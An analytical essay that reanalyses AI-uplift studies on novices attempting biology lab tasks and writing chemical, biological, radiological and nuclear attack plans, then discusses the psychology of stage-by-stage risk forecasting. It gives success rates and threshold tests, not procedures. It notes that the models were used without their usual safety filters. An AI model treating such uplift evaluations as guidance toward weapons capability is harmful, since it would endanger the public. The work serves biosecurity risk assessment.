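For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous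 requests. Participants had no instructor and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in handling liquids and a measurement exercise. Scientists checked samples against a pass mark without knowing which arm they came from. The researchers lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the study ended, but before they knew who was in which arm, because the supplies they had provided made the original mark unrealistic. A forecasting question tied to the original mark could have resolved differently from one tied to the lowered mark.

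Before the trial began, the researchers chose the share of people completing all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

### Testing for independence

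Participants could reach later tasks without passing every earlier one. The warm-up was supposed to come first, but the organisers let people who kept failing it move on after ten days. Participants could work on the cell and DNA tasks at the same time. They had to pass the cell task before starting the virus task, but they didn't have to pass the DNA task because the organisers supplied the DNA.

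The success rate for the virus task therefore already includes success at the cell task, so multiplying all three rates would count the cell task twice. The proper test is to multiply only the rates for the DNA and virus tasks. The table uses the counts that match the published percentages.

| | With AI (77 people) | Without AI (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the cell task | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
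| Passed the virus task | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Passed the DNA task | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Passed all three | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Product of all three rates | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Product of the DNA and virus rates | 2.8% | 2.2% |

If the DNA and virus tasks were independent, about 2.2 people with AI and 1.7 without it would have passed both. Four and five people did, so multiplying the pass rates gives a result that is too low by a factor of 1.8 in the AI arm and 3.0 in the baseline arm, or 2.3 for the two together. In the invented population, where one attacker in ten is skilled, the factor after two stages is 2.5. The 2.3 and 2.5 are close partly by luck, since nine successes are compatible with a true factor anywhere from just above 1 to more than 4.

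However, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If passing one task were independent of passing the other, nine or more people would pass both only about 0.4% of the time, given how many passed each task.

Some of the correlation between passing different tasks comes from the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions, few of whom passed any core task. But all nine people who completed the core tasks were among the 128 who kept attending. If passing one task were independent of passing the other within that group, 4.4 people would be expected to pass both, and the chance of nine or more would still be only about 1%.

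Of all participants, 17% passed the DNA task, but of the 23 who passed the cell and virus tasks, nine (39%) did. Someone forecasting a chain that ends with the DNA task would need the conditional rate of 39%, although most trials would publish only the overall 17%.

Hong and colleagues' statistical models support the same conclusion. Some models gave each participant a personal level of skill, and others treated everyone in the same arm alike. The researchers scored each model on how well it predicted results it had not been fitted to, using a logarithmic score like the one used for forecasts, where higher is better. The best model with personal skill scored −309, and the best without it scored −363. Among participants who kept attending, the scores were −270 and −306.

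It is less clear what this skill consists of. Previous biology experience did not predict success at the cell task, though all the participants were novices and so differed little in experience. Scores on a non-verbal reasoning test did predict it, and the odds of success nearly doubled for each standard deviation increase in score. This is weak evidence, because only 127 people took the test and they took it at the end of the trial, but it suggests that sorting novices into tiers by biology background could leave much of the correlation inside each tier.

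### What multiplying does to the uplift

Multiplying the DNA and virus rates gives an uplift of 1.3, and wrongly including the cell task raises this to 1.6. The observed ratio is 0.79, so multiplying makes AI look helpful even though slightly fewer people completed all the tasks with it.

The error from multiplying is smaller in the AI arm, which could be because AI mainly helps weaker participants. But the evidence for that is very weak. If one more person with AI and one fewer person without it had completed the three tasks, the errors would have been almost equal, at 2.3 and 2.4. The trial can show that the tasks are correlated, but not whether AI changes the correlation.

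Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the trial's organisers, explains the low completion rate by saying that the chance of passing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. This is true if each chance is conditional on passing the earlier tasks. The summary lists pass rates among all participants, which multiply to 2% or less, although about 6% of people passed all three tasks.

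Because so few people completed everything, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a single model after the trial. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical laboratory task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and completing all three core tasks 1.32 times as likely (0.69 to 2.35). These estimates are higher than the observed ratio of 0.79 because the model also uses the other results, and the AI arm did better at four of the five tasks.

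A forecaster who applied the 1.42 to each of three stages would get an uplift of 2.9, more than twice the model's estimate for the three core tasks. One reason is that the model works with odds. Raising everyone's odds by the same factor increases a small chance of success proportionally more than a large one, and the people who complete all three tasks mostly start with larger chances. The 1.42 is therefore a poor number to multiply across stages, but people are likely to use it because it appears in the paper's abstract.

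### The power of an all-stages endpoint

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completing all three tasks, which would be a rise from the observed baseline of 6.6% to about 12%. The trial would therefore have missed an effect of this size roughly two times in three. Its power to detect a tripling of the odds was 73%.

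The number of successes matters more than the number of participants. With five successes in the baseline arm, the AI arm would have needed 13 (17% of its members) for the difference to be statistically significant. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate, a trial needs about 45 people in each arm if 30% succeed without AI, about 350 if 6.6% succeed, and about 2,500 if 1% succeed. Real attack chains have more stages than this trial, so their success rates would probably be lower still.

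The researchers had expected a much higher baseline. From pilot work, they assumed that 53% of people without AI would pass the cell task, 58.5% the DNA task and 42% the virus task. Multiplying these gives 13%. They also assumed a correlation of 0.4 between the cell and virus tasks, which raises the figure to the 18.8% used in their plan. That figure is correct only if the DNA task is independent of the other two, which the results contradict. This mistake made the plan slightly too cautious, but the assumed success rates for the DNA and virus tasks were more than three times too high. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed also expected too many people to succeed.

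Larger trials are difficult to run at the speed of AI development. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's co-authors says that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new leading models came out while the participants were working. The co-author recommends repeating such trials about every six months, and notes that adding another AI model is cheap once the participants are in place.

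Including some more experienced people in the sample would also help, because a higher baseline gives more statistical power for the same money. Participants would be more like the attackers who account for most completed attack chains. But the trial would no longer test whether AI can enable people who could not otherwise do the work at all, a possibility that worries many governments and companies.

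### What per-task results gain and lose

Success rates for single tasks are higher, so a trial can estimate them more precisely. They also suggest where AI helps. In this trial, AI helped most clearly with growing cells, which participants with AI managed about six days sooner on average. On the DNA task, the models often recommended wrong sequences or materials. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others but were no quicker to submit a correct one.

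The evidence for the cell task is suggestive at best. The difference between 69% and 55% has a p-value of 0.059. Among the people who kept attending, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, with a p-value of 0.025. The researchers did not adjust for testing four tasks separately, and neither result meets the stricter threshold of 0.0125, which is the usual 0.05 divided by four. Hong and colleagues argue that an adjustment would be too strict because each task measures a different skill. That is reasonable for someone interested in one particular skill, but less so for someone looking for any sign that AI helps.

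Random assignment also protects less well against differences between the arms when only people who kept attending are counted, because AI might affect who stays. Here 64 people stayed in each arm, so AI had no obvious effect on how many stayed, but the kinds of people who stayed could still differ.

In the DNA task, which covered a single stage, 22 people with AI and 18 without it reached the milestone of producing at least one nearly correct piece of DNA. Of these, 12 with AI (55%) and 14 without it (78%) went on to pass the whole task. Perhaps AI gave bad advice at the end, or perhaps it helped weaker people reach the milestone and they then failed. The ratio of these two pass rates cannot distinguish the explanations, and with numbers this small the difference could also be due to chance.

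The virus task also had a milestone, but people could pass the task without reaching it. In the AI arm, ten people reached the milestone and 14 passed, because the two tests measured different things. Using that milestone as a stage in a chain would exclude some people who succeeded. A stage has to be impossible to skip, and trial organisers should check this in their data before they multiply the stages' success rates.

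Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps in total, and the AI arm was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people take the steps in sequence and an early lead tends to persist. When the researchers modelled each task's steps together, the probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This is decent evidence that AI gets novices further into the work, but much weaker evidence about how many will finish.

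METR's post adds that a trial's results depend on both the model's abilities and its users' skill in drawing them out, so a trial may underestimate what people will achieve with practice. In Active Site's trial, 40% of participants in the AI arm never uploaded an image, although images could have helped with troubleshooting. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

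### Amazon's study of attack plans

In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues had non-experts write attack plans and experts rate them. The study covers more of the attack chain than the laboratory trial, but only through written plans.

There were three groups of roughly 35 to 50 people for each of the four types of attack (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). One group wrote a plan with AI from the start, and another wrote one with only a search engine. The third wrote a plan with a search engine and came back on a second day to revise it with AI. This let the researchers estimate AI's effect on writing a new plan and on improving an existing one. But the group that used only a search engine did not return on the second day, so we can't tell how much plans would have improved with four more hours and no AI.

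To count as a benefit from AI, a gain had to be at least 10% of the scale and statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Both conditions had to hold, on at least one rating, for new plans and for revised ones. Before concluding that the model had crossed the threshold, Gupta and colleagues also required expert-level instruction, practical instructions and a high enough rated chance of success. All four types of attack passed the two tests on instruction, so those tests did not distinguish between them.

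For the last test, the researchers compared the experts' ratings of the whole chain with historical records of how often plots of each type had led to an attack. The table gives the experts' average rating of the chance that a plan made or revised with AI would end in delivery of the weapon (or, in the nuclear scenario, of stolen material).

| Type of attack | Benefit from AI met the rule | Rating by technical experts | Rating by security experts | Historical threshold |
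|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | no | 11% | 23% | 55% |
| Biological | no | 7% | 25% | 26% |
| Radiological | yes | 23% | 25% | 7% |
| Nuclear | no | 8% | 14% | 17% |

Only radiological plans met every test. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content filters, and the researchers report that the revised model no longer crossed the threshold.

The differences between the types of attack depend partly on the thresholds. Radiological plans had to be rated above 7%, because three of 42 past plots led to an attack, while chemical plans had to be rated above 55%. A rating of 11% therefore failed for chemical plans but would have passed for radiological ones. The test is strictest for the types of attack that have succeeded most often, which seems backwards if the aim is to find where AI adds danger.

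The result also depends on which experts' ratings are used. Gupta and colleagues used the lower of the technical and security experts' ratings, which was the technical experts' for every type. For biological plans, the security experts' 25% almost reached the threshold. In a second whole-chain rating, experts estimated the chance that the plan would achieve its intended number of casualties. For biological plans, the technical experts gave 2.6% and the security experts 19.6%, against a threshold of 4%. A different rule for combining the ratings would have reversed that result, although the rule on AI's benefit would still have cleared the biological plans.

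### Comparing the stage ratings with the whole chain

The experts also rated each stage. The rating definitions don't specify whether earlier stages had succeeded, but the technical experts were instructed in written guidelines to assume that they had. Ratings made this way are close to conditional stage probabilities. However, the guidelines also describe this as treating the stages "independently". An expert who took that word literally would ignore what passing a stage reveals about the attacker's ability, and the product of the stage ratings would then be too low.

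Nobody can check this from the published results, because they give stage ratings only as differences between groups. Even with the full figures, a gap between a technical expert's whole-chain rating and the product of that expert's stage ratings would not prove an inconsistency. Technical experts rated whether the science would work at each stage, and security experts rated the practical side and the chance of being caught. The whole-chain rating covered everything, so a technical expert's should normally be lower than the product. It would still be very informative to publish both figures for each plan, rather than averages across plans, because multiplying averages would bring back the error from correlation.

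The ratings can be compared with historical records for one step, from delivery to mass casualties. The two whole-chain ratings differ only by that step, so dividing the chance of mass casualties by the chance of delivery gives the chance of mass casualties once a weapon has been delivered. For chemical plans, the technical experts gave 11% for both, which implies that nearly every delivery would cause at least 100 casualties. In the historical records that Gupta and colleagues used, attackers released a chemical agent in 214 cases and caused at least 100 casualties in 11 of them, or about 5%.

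Many of those attackers probably had smaller aims, so the true figure for the study's scenario could be well above 5%, but it seems very unlikely to be close to 100%. The experts may have repeated their first rating as the second without thinking about what could go wrong after delivery. The ratio for biological plans was 37% among technical experts and 78% among security experts, so the two groups disagreed about this step as well as about whether the attack would get that far.

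### Other results from 2026

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan for making a dangerous virus. Some used an unreleased version of the Beam model and others used Kimi K3, an existing AI model. Because there were few participants and one outlying result, the report concludes only that neither model gave novices material help. Comparing two AI models cannot show how much either one helps relative to no AI. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its planning result provides no conditional probability for any later stage.

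*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, contrasts Active Site's results with a study of eight sets of biology tasks done on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on those tasks as novices with only the internet. This is far above Active Site's ratio of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task, which suggests that AI helps novices more with information than with physical work. A forecast that used 4.16 for the planning stage of a chain and 1.42 for production would combine results from different groups of people, and neither study shows whether the novices whom AI helped with the computer tasks could also do the laboratory work.

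## Do forecasters judge an attack better stage by stage?

If every stage answer is correct, the chain rule gives the correct chance of a completed attack. But people don't necessarily answer four questions better than one, and some critics think dividing a forecast into stages makes it so much worse that nobody should do it. Psychologists have tested parts of this dispute since the 1970s. In their experiments, dividing a question helped when the whole was very hard to estimate and the parts were easier, but otherwise it often made the answers worse.

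### The multiple-stage fallacy

The critics' usual example is a forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%, and Silver put the overall chance at 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on future events, gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

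Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, calls this kind of forecast the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, which quotes him, lists the errors behind it. One is multiplying unconditional probabilities. Silver knew to use conditional ones, but when he judged the later stages he was probably picturing Trump as he looked in August 2015 rather than a candidate who had already survived four rounds.

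Even people who try to condition may not go far enough. It is hard to imagine Trump passing the first four stages and feel as surprised as one would on seeing it happen. Silver's numbers implied a 6% chance of his getting that far. Someone who saw him do it should doubt the ideas about voters that led to the 6%, and should give more weight to people who had expected him to do well. Forecasters of attacks have the same difficulty. Some may be sure that novices cannot manage production, but for the deployment question they have to imagine a novice who has managed it. That should raise their opinion of the novice's other abilities too, but many will answer with the same incapable novice in mind.

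A forecaster may also include a stage that isn't necessary for the outcome. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won so many delegates beforehand that the fight never took place.

People also prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale. If nobody gives any stage more than 80%, ten stages can never multiply to more than 11%, even if all ten are nearly certain. According to Arbital, people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to avoid high probabilities. A sceptic who wants a low answer therefore has a reason to keep adding stages. The market's 75% implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention, and both figures would have sounded rash without a market price to support them. Yudkowsky calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology".

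One election is weak evidence for that conclusion. The market price in March reflected everything people had learned about the race, while Silver's figures assumed only that Trump had passed the earlier stages. Arbital also grants that a low overall probability may have been reasonable in August 2015. If 75% was right for the last two stages and Silver was right about the first four, the total should have been 4.7%, three times his product. An error of that size is serious, but much smaller than the factor of 49 that comes from multiplying unconditional rates in the invented population.

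### What defenders of stages reply

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post that estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death would one day be revived. He called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Jeff Kaufman, who wrote the post, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (jefftk, 2016) that all his probabilities were conditional. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not already collapsed. He thought Yudkowsky might have missed the footnote explaining this.

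Kaufman also answered the other criticisms. He said he had left out alternative routes because he thought each was very unlikely, with physical revival below 0.1%. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had decided how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up. He admitted that an early version had too many catch-all categories of failure, which together came to 75%. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising events and update fully on all of them, and said this was a reason to take such forecasts less seriously.

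Other defenders correctly point out that the chain rule is an identity, so if multiplying the stages gives a wrong answer, either the forecaster conditioned badly or the list treats an optional step as necessary. Question writers can improve the list by removing optional steps and defining stages by what the attacker has achieved. Bad conditioning is harder to fix, because even when a question is carefully worded to specify which attackers to consider, forecasters still have to imagine them.

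Kaufman also defends the method by pointing to business, where companies estimate how many people will complete a process by multiplying the success rates of its steps. He says that this works much better than guessing the total, but gives no figures. More importantly, a company can measure each rate among the people who reached that step, so its rates are already conditional on the earlier steps, whereas nobody has such records for attacks.

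### Too many routes

Listing alternative routes can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If forecasters won't go below 5% for any route, ten independent routes give a 40% chance that at least one works, and twenty give 64%, even if each route has almost no chance of working. People seldom do this calculation explicitly, but someone who argues that an attack is likely because there are many ways to carry it out may be doing it intuitively.

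An attack chain usually contains both required stages and alternative routes. Adding stages lowers the overall estimate and adding routes raises it, so an analyst who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing where to add detail. Organisers can prevent some of this by fixing the tree of stages and routes before anyone gives an estimate, and by having people who disagree about the risk agree on the tree.

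### Judging several events together

Direct answers have their own bias. In Bar-Hillel (1973), *On the subjective probability of compound events*, people chose between a gamble on one simple event and a gamble on a combination of such events. Their choices suggested that they based their estimate for a combination on the probabilities of its parts, and so overestimated the chance that several events would all happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. For example, seven independent events that each have a 90% chance all happen only 48% of the time, but someone whose estimate stays near 90% will prefer betting on all seven to betting on a coin toss.

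Practice doesn't seem to eliminate this overestimation. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave people more experience of the separate events. People's estimates for combinations then followed the true probabilities more closely, but were still too high.

This suggests that forecasters will overestimate the probability of the whole chain if asked for it directly, and that stage questions would help because a computer could do the multiplication. But the gambles had parts with known or learnable probabilities. Multiplying has an obvious advantage when those probabilities are known, whereas forecasters have to guess the probability of each attack stage.

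### Branches that nobody sees

Forecasters also tend to ignore whatever a diagram leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The figures are in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), *Facts vs. Fears*. Students estimated what share of failures each branch caused. Some saw six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", while others saw the same tree without three of the named branches. People who noticed the gap should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

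| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches missing | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The last column comes from people who saw the full tree rather than from repair records, so the experiment measures consistency, not accuracy. The students gave "all other problems" about a third of what it should have had, and the mechanics gave it about half. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which is a little harsh given these numbers. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error but did not fully correct for the missing branches.

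In another study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely. An acquisition question that lists two routes could have the same effect. SaferAI set the probability of unlisted routes to zero. Asking forecasters to estimate it is better, but their estimates will probably still be too low. A whole-chain question doesn't have this problem, because it lists no routes.

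### Does a pull towards the middle favour one question or four?

Yudkowsky's point about middling probabilities has some support. Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans die each year from 41 different causes, giving them only the figure for car accidents as a guide. People overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. They estimated 183 deaths a year from botulism, which killed about 2, and about 24,000 from heart disease, which killed 738,000.

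But the same tendency affects whole-chain questions. Suppose a forecaster always answers with the square root of the true odds, so that odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 and a 90% chance becomes 75%. The table shows the results for three chains, assuming the forecaster conditions correctly.

| Chain | True chance | Whole-chain answer | Product of stage answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented population (0.17, 0.43, 0.71, 0.79) | 4.1% | 17% | 5.8% |
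| Four hard stages (0.1 each) | 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Eight easy stages (0.95 each) | 66% | 58% | 19% |

The product of the stage forecasts is badly wrong for the eight easy stages, which is the case Yudkowsky warns about. For the other two chains, the product is too high, but the whole-chain answer is even further off. The pull towards the middle is therefore a reason to avoid long lists of easy stages, but not short chains of hard ones, which make up most of the attacks that worry governments.

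Forecasters also have good reasons to avoid extreme answers. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one. Telling forecasters to give more extreme answers at every stage would help in cases like Silver's, but most people who are very confident should be less confident.

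### When dividing a question helps

The most direct comparison of the two methods, *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), tested estimates of quantities. It randomly assigned 280 people, recruited through a university newspaper, to estimate a number directly or to estimate parts that multiply to give it. The table gives the typical error as a factor, so 2 means an answer was twice or half the true value.

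| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error, direct | Error, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23 million | 20 | 16 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 17 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
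| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Immigrants from Argentina in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Splitting the question improved the estimates for five of the six very large numbers, though only three of those gains were statistically significant. It worsened the estimates for three of the four smaller numbers. For the very large numbers, dividing one error factor by the other gives a median improvement of about four times. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain as roughly 20-fold because they use the median difference between the two factors.

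The pattern was similar when they reanalysed an earlier study. For six very large numbers that people disagreed about, the typical error fell from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. For five others that were more ordinary, it rose from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that dividing a question works only when the whole is hard to estimate, each part is easier to estimate than the whole, and the errors in the parts are not strongly correlated in the same direction. The wheat question met all three conditions, but the question about Argentine immigrants did not, because people disagreed as much about each part as about the answer.

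An attack chain clearly meets the condition that the whole is hard to judge. Whether the parts are easier depends on the stage. Acquisition may be easier for someone who has seen tests of sellers' screening, but nobody has good evidence on deployment of a biological weapon. The most doubtful condition is that errors at different stages offset each other, because a forecaster who overrates novices will tend to do so at every stage. If the estimates for two stages are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, and with four stages the product is more than double the correct figure.

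There are also limits to how far a result about wheat applies to the chance of an attack. MacGregor and Armstrong mention tiny probabilities as another kind of extreme number but tested only large quantities. Their participants did not have to imagine that something surprising had already happened, which is the hardest part of answering a conditional question.

People's confidence is a poor guide to which method works. Participants who answered in parts thought 33% of their answers were within 10% of the truth, but only 9% were. Those who answered directly expected 39% and got 11%. *Divide and conquer* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) also compared direct estimates with estimates in parts. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, its participants found the parts easier to estimate than the whole, but that doesn't mean their estimates were more accurate.

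### How well forecasters predicted the laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict what share of novices in the Active Site trial would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

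The medians for the other 30 forecasters, who were biosecurity experts, fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All of these medians were too high. Chance could explain the error for the group without AI, since a true success rate of 12% would produce a result this low about 9% of the time. It is very unlikely to explain the error for the group with AI, since even if the true rate had been the superforecasters' 16%, there was only about a 0.4% chance of four or fewer successes.

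Knowing the subject did not help the virologists, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The samples are small, and none of the differences between groups that FRI tested was statistically significant. But the groups stayed in the same order in more than three-quarters of the simulated samples that FRI drew from its data. The 15 most accurate forecasters on 12 questions were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to expertise, there would be about a 1.5% chance that none of the 15 was a virologist.

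The ranking is less clear for uplift. The virologists' ratio was closest to the trial's, because they expected AI to add little to a rate they already thought was high. In percentage points, the superforecasters were closest. They predicted a gain of 8 points and the virologists predicted 10, while the actual result was a loss of 1.4. The trial's range for the ratio, from 0.24 to 2.62, includes every ratio in the table, so the trial doesn't show that any group was wrong about uplift.

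All these forecasts are about the whole result, so they can't show whether stage questions would have done better. The trial's organisers made a stage-by-stage prediction when they planned it. The pass rates they assumed for people without AI multiply to 13%, about as close to the true 6.6% as the median forecaster's 12%. This was partly luck, because two of the three rates were far too high and treating the tasks as independent partly offset this by lowering the total. Allowing for a correlation between two of the tasks was right in principle, but it raised their prediction to 18.8%, further from the true result.

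### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle this. Organisers would randomly assign forecasters to answer either a question about each stage of an event or one question about the whole chain, then compare both groups' forecasts with the outcome.

FRI's survey could have tested this by splitting its 77 forecasters in half. One half would have predicted the share of novices who complete all three tasks. The other half would have predicted the share who pass the cell task, the share of those who then pass the virus task, and the share of those who then pass the DNA task. The organisers would have multiplied each person's three answers and compared the results with the first half's predictions. The correct answers were 55%, 21% and 56% in the group without AI, which multiply to 6.6%, and 69%, 26% and 29% in the group with AI.

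Such a survey doesn't need many more people than FRI had. If the middle half of the answers in each group spans a factor of five, about 47 forecasters per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference between the two groups' typical answers.

One trial can't show which method is more accurate in general. Almost everybody overestimated the novices in this one, so any method that produces lower forecasts would have looked good. If multiplying the stage forecasts simply lowers the answer, it would be less accurate whenever the true value is high. The organisers therefore need many chains, some likely to succeed and some not. If stage questions are more accurate for 70% of chains, about 50 independent chains would give an 80% chance of showing it. If they are more accurate for 90%, a dozen would be enough.

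AI systems attacking simulated company networks could supply many of these, because organisers can vary the system, the network and the computing budget. Runs on similar networks wouldn't be independent, so more would be needed. Drug candidates in clinical trials would also work and involve no dangerous information. However, drug researchers can look up how often candidates pass each phase, and a method that does well with those records might do badly without them.

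A fair comparison also needs a third group, because people who answer three questions will usually think for longer than people who answer one. This group should answer the whole-chain question and write down their reasons, so that they spend as long as the people who answer three. Both formats should express chances in the same way, because wording alone can change answers greatly. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which people who estimated how many of every 100,000 heart attack patients die typically answered about 13,000, close to the true 16,250. People who estimated how many patients survive for each one who dies gave answers that implied only 131 deaths per 100,000. A difference that large could easily hide any effect of dividing the question into stages.
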